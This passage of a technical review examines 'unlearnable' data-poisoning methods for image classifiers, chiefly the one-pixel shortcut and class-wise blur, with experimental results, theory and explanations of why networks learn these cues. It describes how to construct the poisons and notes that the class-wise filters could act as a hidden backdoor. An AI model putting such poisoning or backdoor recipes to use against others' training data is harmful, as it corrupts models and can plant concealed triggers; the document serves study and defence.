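Here D_k is the set of training images in class k. The search picks the position and colour with the highest score and sets that pixel to that colour in every image of the class. It needs no surrogate network and takes about 30 seconds, compared with about half an hour for error-minimising noise.

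To see what the variance does, suppose a class has four greyscale images, the new colour is white (value 1), and there are only two candidate pixels.

| Pixel | Original brightness | Change to white | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0, 0.0, 0.1, 0.9 | 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.1425 | 5.3 |
| B | 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.0050 | 120 |

Pixel A has the larger mean change, but in the fourth image it is already almost white. Its neighbours there are probably bright too, so a white dot would hardly stand out. Brightness at A also varies so much that images of other classes may well be white at the same spot. Pixel B is not close to white in any of the four original images.

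The point about other classes is an assumption that the method does not check. The score uses only images of the class itself, so two classes could get the same pixel and colour.

Because only extreme colours are allowed, the winning colour always differs from the original by at least half the brightness range, averaged over channels and images. A channel value's distances from 0 and 1 add up to 1, so across three channels the total changes for a colour and its opposite, such as black and white, add up to 3 in every image. The two totals therefore have the same variance, and the colour with the larger mean, which is at least 1.5, scores higher. Kim and Sandoval-Segura found that the largest change to a channel averages 0.68, which fits this minimum.

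The formula also favours vivid colours. Suppose a pixel is always grey, with the same brightness v in all three channels. Turning it white changes it by 3(1 − v), and turning it red changes it by (1 − v) + v + v, or 1 + v. If v averages 0.5, the mean change is 1.5 in both cases, but the variance for white is nine times as large because v is multiplied by three. Red therefore scores nine times as high as white. Many pixels in photographs are nearly grey, so the search probably picks mostly vivid colours, which are also rarer in photographs than black or white. The search can set a channel to zero as well as to its maximum, so it does not simply maximise the values of the pixel, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, which would allow only white.

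OPS differs from the one-pixel attack that Su, Vargas and Sakurai published in 2019. Their attack searches for one pixel whose change makes a network trained on ordinary images misclassify a particular test image. The pixel differs from image to image, and restoring its original value restores the original prediction. OPS alters the images a network will be trained on, uses the same pixel for a whole class, and causes errors on unaltered images. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026) lists work on the test-time attack, including faster searches, detection, and physical attacks against traffic-sign recognition.

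### How far accuracy falls

Wu and colleagues trained six architectures on three versions of CIFAR-10: clean images, images with error-minimising noise made with a ResNet-18, and images with one pixel overwritten. CVT and CCT in the table are compact vision transformers designed for small datasets.

| Network | Clean images | OPS | Error-minimising noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 94.10% | 11.45% | 23.72% |
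| WideResNet-28-10 | 96.08% | 12.76% | 23.96% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.01% | 15.56% | 19.58% |
| CCT-7-3×1 | 88.98% | 17.95% | 27.06% |
| CVT-7-4 | 87.46% | 18.21% | 27.60% |
| LeNet-5 | 70.27% | 22.19% | 26.98% |

OPS lowers clean test accuracy more than the noise does on every network. The noise works best on ResNet-18, the architecture used to generate it, whereas OPS is generated without a network. All six networks reached very high accuracy on the OPS training images after a few passes through the data, much sooner than on clean images.

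Sandoval-Segura and colleagues later trained a ResNet-18 on the published OPS images and got almost the same result, 15.35%. These figures are for ordinary training with random crops and flips. The cue still works under adversarial training, but augmentations that hide part of the image weaken it considerably.

Wu and colleagues tested whether larger networks would learn the picture as well as the pixel. They trained WideResNets, which are residual networks with more filters per layer, in six sizes from 0.37 million to 145.84 million weights. From smallest to largest, their clean test accuracies were 21.20%, 14.74%, 21.75%, 18.01%, 15.36% and 18.04%. Accuracy did not rise steadily with size, although the largest network had almost 400 times as many weights as the smallest. With only one figure per size, differences of a few points may be due to chance.

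Wu and colleagues also tested larger images. They cropped images from the first 100 classes of ImageNet to 224 × 224 pixels and changed one of the 50,176 pixels in each. Accuracy fell from 76.18% to 9.68% for a ResNet-18, from 64.26% to 10.38% for a ResNet-50, and from 75.14% to 11.48% for a DenseNet-121.

With 100 classes, however, guessing would score only 1%. These networks still scored about ten times that, whereas the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 scored only about one and a half times what guessing would. So the ImageNet networks apparently learned something about the pictures as well. The ResNet-50 is deeper than the ResNet-18 and would normally do better, so its low clean accuracy also suggests that the training settings did not suit it.

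### Evidence that networks use the pixel

The most direct way to test whether a network relies on the altered pixel is to restore the original in the training images. After hundreds of passes over the OPS training images, the ResNet-18 classified 99.97% of them correctly, but only 15.48% once the original pixels were restored.

A ResNet-18 trained on clean images classified 99.52% of the OPS images correctly, so changing one pixel left the information needed to recognise the objects intact.

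Wu and colleagues also took the difference δ between each altered image and its original, added it to another, randomly chosen photograph, and gave the result the label of the image δ came from. The OPS-trained network predicted that label 72.43% of the time, while a network trained on clean images predicted it 9.82% of the time, about as often as guessing would. In the same test with error-minimising noise, a network trained on that noise predicted it 48.97% of the time.

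The figure of 72.43% probably understates how closely the network's predictions follow the pixel. The test adds the difference between the target colour and the original pixel to another image, which preserves the position exactly but often changes the resulting colour. For example, if the target value in a channel is 1 and the original image had 0.8, the difference is 0.2. Adding that to a photograph with 0.1 at the same position gives 0.3 instead of 1.

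Kim and Sandoval-Segura added the pixels to test images, which their OPS-trained ResNet-18 had not seen in training. The network classified 86.33% of the images correctly when each had the pixel for its own class, and 0.86% when each had the pixel for the next class in the list (airplanes had the automobile pixel, for example). A network that used only the pixel would score 100% and 0%.

When each image was given the pixel of a randomly chosen class, the network classified 12.41% of images correctly. One image in ten receives its own class's pixel by chance, which should contribute about 8.6 points. The remaining 3.8 points must come from images with a wrong pixel, so the network got about 4% of those right, compared with 0.86% when every image had the next class's pixel. Either the picture still had a small influence, or some of the pixels were similar enough for the network to confuse them.

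The overwritten pixel is also visible in the weights of a much simpler model. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a linear model on the OPS images, without access to the originals, and displayed its weights as images, one for each class.

Similar experiments in psychology predate OPS. In *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks*, Malhotra and Bowers (2019) wanted to know whether convolutional networks prefer shape to other cues, as people do. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 224 × 224 pixels and gave each class one pixel with a randomly chosen position and colour. They then trained a VGG-16 and a ResNet-101, both pretrained on ImageNet, on the altered images. The networks were almost always right when a test image had its own class's pixel, always wrong when it had another class's, and no better than chance when it had none.

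The pixel can vary between images and still serve as a cue. In *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) drew its position and colour for each image at random from a range around a value typical of the class. The networks still classified images with the pixel almost perfectly. Without it, they did little better than guessing, though the ResNet-101 did somewhat better than the VGG-16.

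A network can also use the pixel for some classes and the picture for others. When Malhotra and colleagues added a pixel to images from only three of the ten classes, a VGG-16 learned to recognise the other seven with nearly 90% accuracy. On the three altered classes, it was almost perfect with the pixel and worse than guessing without it. This would happen if the network had learned that an image without a pixel belongs to one of the other seven classes. Learning to recognise those seven from the picture evidently didn't lead it to recognise the other three that way.

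Leaving the pixel out of some training images weakens the shortcut. When only 90% of the training images had it, accuracy on images without it rose to about 70%, compared with about 90% after training on unaltered images. When 70% had it, accuracy was higher but still below that of training on unaltered images. Weight decay, which penalises large weights and is meant to favour more general solutions, lowered accuracy on images without the pixel.

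### What the cue consists of

The overwritten pixel has a fixed position and colour. Wu and colleagues changed these one at a time and trained a ResNet-18 on each version.

| Pixel in the training images | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.01% |
| Position and colour from the full search | 15.56% |
| Position and colour from a search on 1% of the images | 32.87% |
| Position from the search, random colours | 46.22% |
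| Random position and colour, fixed for each class | 50.67% ± 11.29% |
| Colour fixed for each class, varying positions | 85.34% |

Searching for the pixel clearly lowers accuracy further than choosing it at random: the result is more than three standard deviations below the average of ten random runs. But random pixels still lower accuracy by more than 40 percentage points on average, so the effect doesn't depend on finding one of a few special pixels. Results also vary between the random runs, with some choices working much better than others.

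The search needs little data. When it used only 1% of CIFAR-10 (500 images, or about 50 per class), the resulting pixels still reduced accuracy to 32.87%. Wu and colleagues then added random noise of up to 8/255 to the images left out of the search, to imitate people who alter their own pictures before uploading them. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 32.10%.

Position alone is a stronger cue than colour. When the colours are random, the images of a class share only a position where the pixel is likely to look out of place, yet this is enough to halve the accuracy. Without the searched colour, the searched position is hardly better than a random pixel that keeps its colour.

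The weak effect of colour is more surprising. In that experiment, Wu and colleagues assigned each class a colour and painted it on one pixel in each image, choosing the pixel that differed from it most. In the class assigned black, for example, the brightest pixel of each image became black. The network still learned the pictures almost normally, even though a convolutional filter should easily find a strongly contrasting dot anywhere in an image.

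One likely reason is that photographs already contain plenty of black, white and brightly coloured pixels, so finding one somewhere in an image is weak evidence of its class. The colours were also less distinct than in the full method, because there are only eight extreme colours and two of the ten classes had to have less extreme ones.

Malhotra and Bowers also used random pixels that stayed the same within a class, but their networks' accuracy fell all the way to chance. Crops and flips may account for part of the difference. Wu and colleagues used both, and these moved the pixel during training, while Malhotra and Bowers describe neither.

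Enlarging the images may also have helped the network find the pixel. Enlarging a picture sevenfold makes it smoother, and a sharp dot added afterwards stands out more against a smooth background. Malhotra and colleagues instead regard the large images as a harder test, because the network has to find one informative pixel among 50,176 rather than 1,024. Image size can't be the whole explanation, since they obtained a very similar pattern with images of the original size and a network trained from scratch.

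### How a convolutional network can use position

Geirhos and colleagues did not expect convolutional networks to learn a rule based on position. In the simplest case, moving a dot in the image only changes where a filter responds. Many networks, including ResNets, then average the responses over all positions before assigning a class, which should remove the remaining information about location.

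Random crops and flips make the task harder. The usual CIFAR-10 crop adds a black border four pixels wide and then cuts out a 32 × 32 window, so the overwritten pixel can land anywhere in a 9 × 9 square around its original position, or in the mirror image of that square. The crop can also remove a pixel at the edge of the image. A pixel halfway along one side survives 56% of the possible crops, and a pixel in a corner survives only 31%. The scoring formula does not account for this, so it can select a position near the edge that many crops will remove.

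Cropping and flipping turn the cue from an exact position into a rough region. Each class can have up to 2 × 81 = 162 possible positions, so ten classes can have up to 1,620 between them, more than the image's 1,024 pixels. Some regions will therefore usually overlap. This would explain why position and colour work so much better together than separately. The colour distinguishes classes whose regions overlap, and the region distinguishes the planted dot from pixels of the same colour elsewhere in the photograph.

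The network must still tell the regions apart. Wu and colleagues do not explain how, so what follows is inference. A filter at the edge of an image extends beyond the pixels, and most networks fill the empty positions with zeros. The filter can therefore produce a different result at the edge than in the middle, and each later layer can carry this difference further inwards. Deeper layers could then respond differently to a dot near the top left than to the same dot near the centre.

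The black border added before cropping could help too. If a crop shifts the photograph three pixels to the right, a black strip three pixels wide appears on the left. The overwritten pixel stays the same distance from the photograph's edge, so the network could judge the pixel's position from that edge. The contents of the picture give further hints, since sky is more often at the top of a photograph and ground at the bottom.

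Contrast probably matters as much as location. A filter that subtracts the neighbouring values from the centre responds strongly to an isolated dot and hardly at all to a smooth area. A randomly coloured dot would sometimes blend into its surroundings, which may be one reason that version of the cue is weaker.

An experiment by Malhotra and colleagues supports the idea that the first layer has to pick out the pixel. They replaced the first layer of a VGG-16 with 64 Gabor filters that stayed fixed during training. These filters are striped patterns that fade out towards the edges, and they are a standard model of cells in the early visual cortex. Once each cycle of the stripes was four or five pixels long, accuracy was about the same whether test images had the right pixel, the wrong one or none.

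With the protective filters, accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 fell from about 95% to about 70%. Part of that loss may come from the greyscale images used in this experiment, which also removed any colour from the cue. Malhotra and colleagues point out that the filters do not create a preference for shape, so a cue large enough to pass through them would still work.

A single-pixel change is spread evenly over all spatial frequencies, so a Gabor filter, which responds only to a limited range of them, discards most of it. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (Liu, Zhao and Larson, 2023) treats the pixel as an extreme high-frequency pattern. That is not strictly accurate, but the pixel does stand out most clearly at high frequencies, because photographs have most of their energy at low ones.

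### Other architectures and larger marks

If convolutional networks can work out position only indirectly, architectures with more direct access to it might learn local cues more readily. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) tested this by adding a white 4 × 4-pixel square to images, in a different place for each class. They trained convolutional networks, vision transformers and multilayer perceptrons, simpler networks with a separate weight for every pixel. The datasets were CIFAR-10 and collections of handwritten digits, clothing and house numbers.

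Suhail and Sethi subtracted each network's accuracy on normal test images from its accuracy on test images with the square. All networks were nearly perfect on the images with the square. On all four datasets, the difference was largest for the transformers, smaller for the perceptrons and smallest for the convolutional networks. They also used a second network to reconstruct what the trained classifiers had learned. The reconstructions from convolutional networks still resembled the objects, while those from transformers were distorted and dominated by traces of the square.

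The difference in accuracy is an imperfect measure because it doesn't account for how well each architecture would do after normal training. Perceptrons are much worse than convolutional networks at recognising CIFAR-10 images even without a shortcut. A perceptron that learned the pictures as well as it could, and used the square whenever it was there, would still show a large difference. This matters less for handwritten digits, which all three architectures can learn well, and the ranking there was the same.

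In a follow-up with the same title, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) examined what gives transformers access to position. A transformer normally adds a positional encoding to each image patch, which is a set of numbers that indicates the patch's location. Without these encodings, it treats the patches as an unordered collection. Transformers with encodings again showed the largest difference, while those without were much closer to the convolutional networks. This is good evidence that the encodings help a transformer learn a cue that depends on position.

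The abstract of the follow-up gives the opposite impression, because it singles out transformers without positional encodings as the models that almost entirely ignore the picture. It may be referring to a second cue that Suhail and colleagues added, a change in brightness that differed by class. But they plot the comparison of architectures only for the position cue, so a claim about brightness would be hard to assess. They also found that higher learning rates increased the reliance on the square, and that long training reinforced it.

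The ranking does not hold for OPS. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the two compact transformers kept about 18% accuracy, slightly more than the ResNet-18 and clearly more than the DenseNet-121. LeNet-5, a small convolutional network whose final layers have separate weights for each position, kept the most accuracy. Access to position evidently did not limit the damage.

A difference between the cues may explain this. The white square looks the same in every class, so only its position indicates the label, which puts convolutional networks at a disadvantage. The pixel in OPS can also have a different colour for each class, and a convolutional filter can detect colour directly. The compact transformers are also an imperfect comparison, because the CCT model uses convolutions to split up the image before its transformer layers. Which architecture is most vulnerable therefore seems to depend on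 the cue.

The damage may also reach different depths in the network. *Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) compares how patch-like marks planted in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images affect the layers of convolutional networks. Marks affected deeper layers more when they appeared in every image of a class rather than only some, and when they were limited to one class rather than shared between classes. OPS puts its pixel in every image of a class and usually gives each class a different pixel, so it should affect the deeper layers strongly. Tsoy and Konstantinov attribute much of the loss of accuracy to the networks forgetting features unrelated to the mark.

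## A different slight blur for each class

The class-wise blur (CUDA) passes all images of a class through the same small filter, and a network can learn to recognise the filter's traces in any picture. Unlike the one-pixel shortcut, it doesn't tie each class to a particular place in the image.

### Making the filters

Sadasivan and colleagues make each CIFAR-10 filter from a 3 × 3 grid, setting one randomly chosen entry to 1 and drawing the other eight at random between 0 and 0.3. They convolve every image in a class with that class's filter, then divide each result by its largest value so that all pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Blurring all of CIFAR-10 takes about 11 seconds. For ImageNet-100, the first 100 classes of ImageNet, the filters are 9 × 9 and the other entries are drawn between 0 and 0.06.

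The upper limit for the random entries sets the strength of the blur. A limit of 0.1 also worked against ordinary training, but a countermeasure meant to reverse the blur brought accuracy back to about 78%, so Sadasivan and colleagues chose 0.3.

The entry of 1 copies the picture, and the other eight entries add fainter copies, each shifted by about a pixel. Those eight entries add up to 1.2 on average, so the faint copies together usually outweigh the main one. All nine add up to 2.2 on average, which would more than double the brightness of a uniform area. Dividing by the largest value reverses this brightening, but it also brightens pictures that had no bright areas.

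The main copy stays in place only if the 1 is in the centre of the grid. If it is in any of the other eight positions, the filter also moves the picture by one pixel, which leaves a trace at the border. For example, suppose each new value is mainly a copy of the pixel above it. The top row has no pixels above it, and filters usually treat missing pixels as zero. In a uniform picture, the average filter would then make the top row about 41% as bright as the middle, and the other three edges about 80% as bright.

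Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Detecting and Corrupting Convolution-based Unlearnable Examples* that the edges of these blurred images tend towards black. A simple classifier given only the summed edge pixels distinguished blurred CIFAR-10 images from other kinds of unlearnable images with an average accuracy of 89.21%. They did not test whether the edges can also be used to predict the class, but the position of the 1 differs between most classes, so a network could probably use the edges as a second cue.

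### What a blur does to each frequency

The main cue is easiest to understand in one dimension. Take a filter with the weights a, 1, a and apply it to a wave of frequency ω, where n is the position in the row:

$$a\cos(\omega(n-1))+\cos(\omega n)+a\cos(\omega(n+1))=(1+2a\cos\omega)\cos(\omega n)$$

The result is the same wave multiplied by 1 + 2a cos ω, the filter's gain at that frequency. The gains for a mild and a stronger blur are as follows.

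| Pattern in the row | ω | Gain, a = 0.1 | Gain, a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform brightness | 0 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Repeats every four pixels | π/2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Alternates from pixel to pixel | π | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Highest frequency relative to lowest | | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Away from its ends, a row of alternating white and black pixels (1, 0, 1, 0) becomes 1, 0.2, 1, 0.2 under the mild blur and 1, 0.6, 1, 0.6 under the stronger one.

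Dividing an image by its largest value multiplies the strength of every frequency by the same number, so the ratios in the last row stay the same. Shifting the image leaves the strength of each frequency almost unchanged. A model can therefore predict the label from the balance of fine and coarse detail in any part of the image that has some detail, and random crops do not remove this cue.

A network receives only the blurred picture, so it cannot calculate the gain directly. But energy falls off towards high frequencies at similar rates in different photographs, and the two filters in the table change the relative strength of the finest detail by amounts that differ by a factor of 2.7. The network can therefore probably tell the filters apart in most pictures. An airplane against a clear sky would be harder because it has little fine detail.

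The actual filters leave more clues than this example because each has eight random entries instead of a single value a. For instance, a filter with larger weights to the left and right than above and below weakens vertical stripes more than horizontal ones.

### Easy to detect locally, but spread over the image

The blur is a local cue because a small filter can detect it. A filter with the weights −1, 2, −1 gives zero on uniform areas and responds most strongly to alternating pixels, so the average size of its output indicates how much fine detail there is. Averaging the responses over all positions makes the one-pixel cue harder for a network to use but should make the blur easier to recognise, since each textured patch adds a little evidence.

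In other respects the cue is not local, because it changes nearly the whole image. Liu and colleagues found that pixel values in CIFAR-10 change by 21.87/255 on average, nearly three times the usual limit for faint noise. But this figure and the large ℓ2 norm probably overstate the size of the cue, because they include the picture's shift and its change in overall brightness. A one-pixel shift can greatly alter the values along every outline, yet it is little help in identifying the class once random crops move the picture by up to four pixels.

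Liu and colleagues also tested a version of the blur in which they limited the change to each pixel value to at most 8/255. A ResNet-18 trained on these images with crops and flips reached 87.45% accuracy, compared with 24.74% for the full blur and 91.45% for clean images. Without crops and flips, accuracy was 65.47% for the limited blur, 10.35% for the full blur and 83.93% for clean images.

The blur thus loses most of its effect under a limit at which error-minimising noise remains highly effective. Lower amplitude may not be the only reason, because clipping reduces the large changes along outlines but not the small ones elsewhere, so the result is no longer the image convolved with a single filter. A very mild blur would be a better test of whether the cue needs a high amplitude.

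A comparison on ImageNet-100 shows the advantage of a cue that covers the whole image. In *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*, Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18s with an augmentation that crops each picture to a random part and resizes it. Accuracy was 77.66% with clean images and 6.10% with the class-wise blur, but 51.00% with the one-pixel shortcut, even with five pixels changed per image instead of one. They attribute the pixels' weak effect to the cropping, which can easily remove them. Resizing also stretches the blur, which changes its frequencies, but evidently not enough to make the blurs of different classes indistinguishable.

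### One filter for all classes or one for each

Loss of detail explains only a small part of the damage from blurring each class with a different filter. Sadasivan and colleagues tested this by blurring all of CIFAR-10 with a single filter, made in the same way as the class-specific ones. A ResNet-18 trained on these images reached 90.47% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 94.66% after training on clean images and 18.48% after training with a different filter for each class. The comparison is imperfect because one filter cannot represent all ten class-specific filters equally well.

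Sadasivan and colleagues then blurred the test images as well. Over three runs, the networks trained on class-wise blur averaged 99.91% accuracy when each test image had the filter of its own class, and 2.53% when each had the filter of the next class in the list. On unblurred test images, they averaged 21.34%. Anyone who knows the filters can therefore largely choose which class the network will predict, and Sadasivan and colleagues point out that this could serve as a hidden backdoor.

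Kim and Sandoval-Segura found a weaker effect in a similar test. Their network correctly classified 93.17% of test images when each was filtered with its own class's filter, 6.38% with the next class's filter, and 14.88% with a randomly chosen filter.

The random-filter test best shows whether the picture still matters. A network that ignored the picture would score about 10%, even if it often mistook one filter for another, because the filters are unrelated to the true labels. The network scored 4.88 percentage points above that. With 10,000 test images, chance cannot plausibly explain the difference, so the picture must have had some influence. The same test gave 12.41% for the one-pixel shortcut, so the picture seems to matter slightly more to a network trained on the blur.

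### Results on other datasets and networks

Research groups differ on how much accuracy remains after training on blurred images. All figures in the table are for ResNet-18 networks tested on clean images.

| Training images and source | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, Sadasivan and colleagues | 94.66% | 76.27% | 80.66% |
| Blurred, Sadasivan and colleagues | 18.48% | 12.69% | 8.96% |
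| Clean, Kim and Sandoval-Segura | 94.34% | 74.41% | 81.76% |
| Blurred, Kim and Sandoval-Segura | 23.25% | 17.33% | 2.68% |
| Blurred, Li and colleagues | 26.49% | 14.31% | 25.74% |
| Blurred, Huang, Styborski and colleagues | 21.89% | – | 6.10% |

The results are within about eight points of each other on CIFAR-10 but range from 2.68% to 25.74% on ImageNet-100. The groups used different numbers of training passes and different batch sizes, and their random filters may also have differed, but none of them isolated the cause. A single figure for ImageNet-100 is therefore weak evidence of how strong the cue is.

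Guessing would score 1% on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. The CIFAR-100 networks score at least 12%, so they must have learned something about the pictures. One possible reason is that a hundred random 3 × 3 filters are harder to tell apart than ten, so the network would gain more from learning about the picture. The 9 × 9 filters for ImageNet-100 have 80 random entries each and should be easier to tell apart, which would fit the lower accuracy three of the groups found on ImageNet-100.

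The effect also occurs in architectures other than ResNet. On blurred CIFAR-10, Sadasivan and colleagues measured a test accuracy of 21.10% for MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, and 24.85% for DeiT, a vision transformer. The effect also persists without colour, since a ResNet-18 trained and tested on greyscale versions reached only 20.12%.

### A theorem for two classes

Sadasivan and colleagues also analyse the blur mathematically, in a simplified setting with two classes:

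$$x\sim\mathcal N(y\mu,\,I),\qquad y\in\{-1,+1\}$$

Each image x is a list of d numbers. It is the class average, μ for one class and −μ for the other, plus independent random noise with a variance of 1 in every number. The best possible classifier checks whether the weighted sum μᵀx is positive. Its accuracy depends only on the length of μ. For example, a length of 2 gives an accuracy of 97.7%.

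The blur for class y is the one-dimensional filter with weights a_y, 1, a_y, where a_y lies between 0 and 0.5. Applying it multiplies x by a matrix A_y with ones on the diagonal and a_y directly beside them. The blurred images of class y have the average yA_yμ. Their covariance, which describes how strongly the numbers vary and how they vary together, is A_y².

The best boundary between two classes lies where an image is equally probable under both. The logarithm of each probability contains a term with squares of the pixel values, and the covariance determines its weights. On clean data, the two classes have the same covariance, so the squares cancel and the boundary is flat. After two different blurs, they no longer cancel, and the boundary becomes quadratic:

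$$x^\top\big(A_{-1}^{-2}-A_{1}^{-2}\big)x+2\mu^\top\big(A_{-1}^{-1}+A_{1}^{-1}\big)x+c=0$$

The constant c depends only on the two filters and the number of pixels. The classifier predicts class +1 when the left-hand side is positive and −1 when it is negative.

The squared term measures the balance of frequencies. Both matrices act on sine waves by multiplying them by the gains calculated above, so the term adds up the energy at each frequency with the weight

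$$\frac{1}{(1+2a_{-1}\cos\omega)^2}-\frac{1}{(1+2a_{1}\cos\omega)^2}$$

If class −1 has a = 0.1 and class +1 has a = 0.3, the weight is about 0.3 for the lowest frequencies and −4.7 for the highest, so fine detail is strong evidence for class −1, which has the weaker blur. A linear classifier cannot measure the energy at each frequency, because positive and negative noise values are equally likely. The same symmetry limits linear models on autoregressive noise.

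This classifier fails on clean images because they have so much fine detail that it assigns them to the class with the weaker blur. Suppose there are 100 pixels, μ has length 2, and the difference between the classes is spread evenly over all frequencies. On unblurred images, the left-hand side of the boundary equation then averages about −54 for class +1 and −91 for class −1, with a typical spread of about 27 in class +1. Nearly all images from both classes therefore fall on the negative side, and accuracy drops from 97.7% to about 50%.

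The theorem itself guarantees only that, for any nonzero μ and any filter for one class, there is a filter for the other such that the best classifier for the blurred data does worse on clean data than the best classifier for clean data. Some loss is to be expected, because the flat boundary is already the best one for clean data and a different boundary can only do worse. Sadasivan and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the accuracy, but where their conditions for a useful bound hold, it is still above 50%, the rate for guessing between two classes. In simulations with 100 numbers per image, accuracy tended to fall further as the blur became stronger.

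This is far weaker than the collapse from 94.66% to 18.48% on CIFAR-10. The noise in the model is independent from pixel to pixel, which makes the blur easier to recognise than in real photographs, where neighbouring pixels are already strongly related. The classifier in the theorem is by definition the best one for the blurred data, so the result does not show that a deep network trained in many small steps will find a similar rule.

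Li and colleagues used the same kind of simulated data to test whether the filter has to depend on the class. Clean test accuracy rose when they made the blur matrices more varied within a class or more similar between classes. This agrees with the experiment in which one filter for all of CIFAR-10 did little harm. *Unlearnable 3D Point Clouds* (2024) extends the theory beyond blurs, using a similar two-class model to explain why three-dimensional shapes become unlearnable when each class is rotated and rescaled differently.

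### An explanation based on training steps

Huang, Styborski and colleagues object that the Gaussian model may not fit real images and does not describe a deep network. They instead analyse a single training step for the first layer of a convolutional network.

They first compare the step computed from blurred images with the one computed from clean images. For very small steps, the one from clean images reduces the loss on clean images more than a step in any other direction. This is correct, but it applies to almost any change to the training images, including the universal blur that lowered accuracy by only about four percentage points. It therefore cannot explain why class-wise filters do so much more damage.

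They then look at how the filters of different classes interact. After a training step, the first layer's weights contain traces of the blurred training images. When the network next processes an image of class c, its response depends partly on how class c's filter overlaps with the filters of the other classes. A filter overlaps most with itself in the centre, but two different filters usually overlap most somewhere else, because their entries of 1 are in different positions. For 9 × 9 filters, the positions differ with probability 80/81, or about 98.8%. Information from the image's own class therefore arrives in the right place, while information from the other classes usually arrives displaced and blurred.

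The proof requires the random entries to be small enough. The ImageNet settings satisfy this, but the usual CIFAR-10 settings do not. Huang, Styborski and colleagues still report similar behaviour on CIFAR-10. How much the displacement matters is also unclear. On CIFAR-10, two filters can displace the picture relative to each other by at most two pixels in each direction, which is less than random crops do. The researchers' explanation also includes the different patterns of blur, which seem more likely to survive training with crops.

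### Successors that leave the picture sharper

Li and colleagues made two variants of the class-wise blur, one acting only along rows and the other only along columns. A ResNet-18 trained on each reached 39.65% and 40.36% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so both variants are weaker than the original. In their formula, all the nonzero weights of a filter have the same value, which depends on the class. If the filters also have the same length, the classes differ in brightness and not in their balance of frequencies, which makes the results hard to compare with the original.

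The method that Huang, Styborski and colleagues propose, Imperfect Restoration Poisoning, is more effective. It works in three steps:

1. Blur all images of a class with a random filter, as in CUDA.
2. Find the second filter that best restores the original pixel values from the blurred ones, on average over the class.
3. Combine the two filters into one and apply it to the original images.

A small filter cannot exactly reverse a blur. If it could, the combined filter would leave the pictures unchanged and there would be no cue. In the one-dimensional example, if all frequencies are equally strong in the original, the best three-weight restoring filter changes the gains from 1.6, 1.0 and 0.4 to 0.86, 1.17 and 0.72 for a = 0.3, and from 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 to 0.98, 1.02 and 0.98 for a = 0.1. This removes most of the blur, but each class keeps its own pattern of errors.

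These leftover patterns lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy more than the blur did, to 10.39% on CIFAR-10 and 1.98% on ImageNet-100, compared with 21.89% and 6.10% for CUDA in the same experiments. The images were also closer to the originals. On a common index of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the ImageNet-100 images averaged 0.775, compared with 0.561 for CUDA.

The combined filter is about twice as wide as the original, but its width alone does not explain its strength. Huang, Styborski and colleagues made filters of the same size by combining two random blurs, or a random blur with a random sharpening filter, and neither combination matched the restored version. A less noticeable filter can therefore be easier for a network to learn, so visible blur is not what makes these cues effective.

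The new filters also have more effect on self-supervised learning, in which a network first learns without labels by matching altered versions of the same picture. A linear classifier then learns the labels from the network's internal features. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.55% with clean images and 87.79% with the one-pixel shortcut, but only 66.58% with CUDA and 43.24% with the restored version. Huang, Styborski and colleagues explain that this training discards whatever its crops, flips and colour changes disrupt, and the traces of a filter survive them. Random sharpening combined with the removal of high frequencies does weaken CUDA considerably, as expected if the network identifies the class from the balance of frequencies.

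## Frequency cues in ordinary photographs

A network trained on class-wise blur can identify a class by its balance of coarse and fine detail. Classes of ordinary photographs also differ in that balance. For example, zebra stripes add energy at middle and high frequencies. Nobody planted these cues, so researchers have to examine the trained network to find which frequencies it relies on. Many expect it to rely on low frequencies because of experiments on regression, where a network predicts a number instead of a class.

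### Low frequencies first in regression

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network to reproduce a curve that adds up ten sine waves:

$$\lambda(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{10}A_i\sin(2\pi k_i z+\varphi_i)$$

The input z is a single number between 0 and 1, and the waves complete 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles over that range. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. Rahaman and colleagues call this tendency spectral bias.

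Their explanation is that a small change to the weights alters the slowly varying parts of the network's output more than the rapidly varying parts. They derive a limit on how quickly training can correct an error at frequency k. When the input is a single number, this limit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k. By that estimate, the wave with 50 cycles can improve only about a tenth as fast as the wave with 5.

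Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, found the same order in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits. They state explicitly that this result is not about coarse and fine detail in pictures.

### Two meanings of frequency

Image frequency is how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next. Xu and colleagues measured response frequency, which is how quickly a network's output changes as its input changes. In the sine-wave experiment, the input is a position on the curve, so the curve's frequency is also the response frequency. An image classifier's input is all the pixel values of an image, so the two frequencies can differ completely.

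Spectral bias favours rules whose output varies smoothly with the pixel values, whatever level of image detail they use. For example, a rule could weight the pixels +1 and −1 in a chessboard pattern and add up the results. Its output changes in proportion to each pixel value, which is about as simple as a response can be, yet it measures the strength of the finest pattern an image can contain. Another rule could switch between two classes each time the average brightness rises by one step. This rule uses only the lowest image frequency, but it would be hard for a network to learn because its output jumps back and forth.

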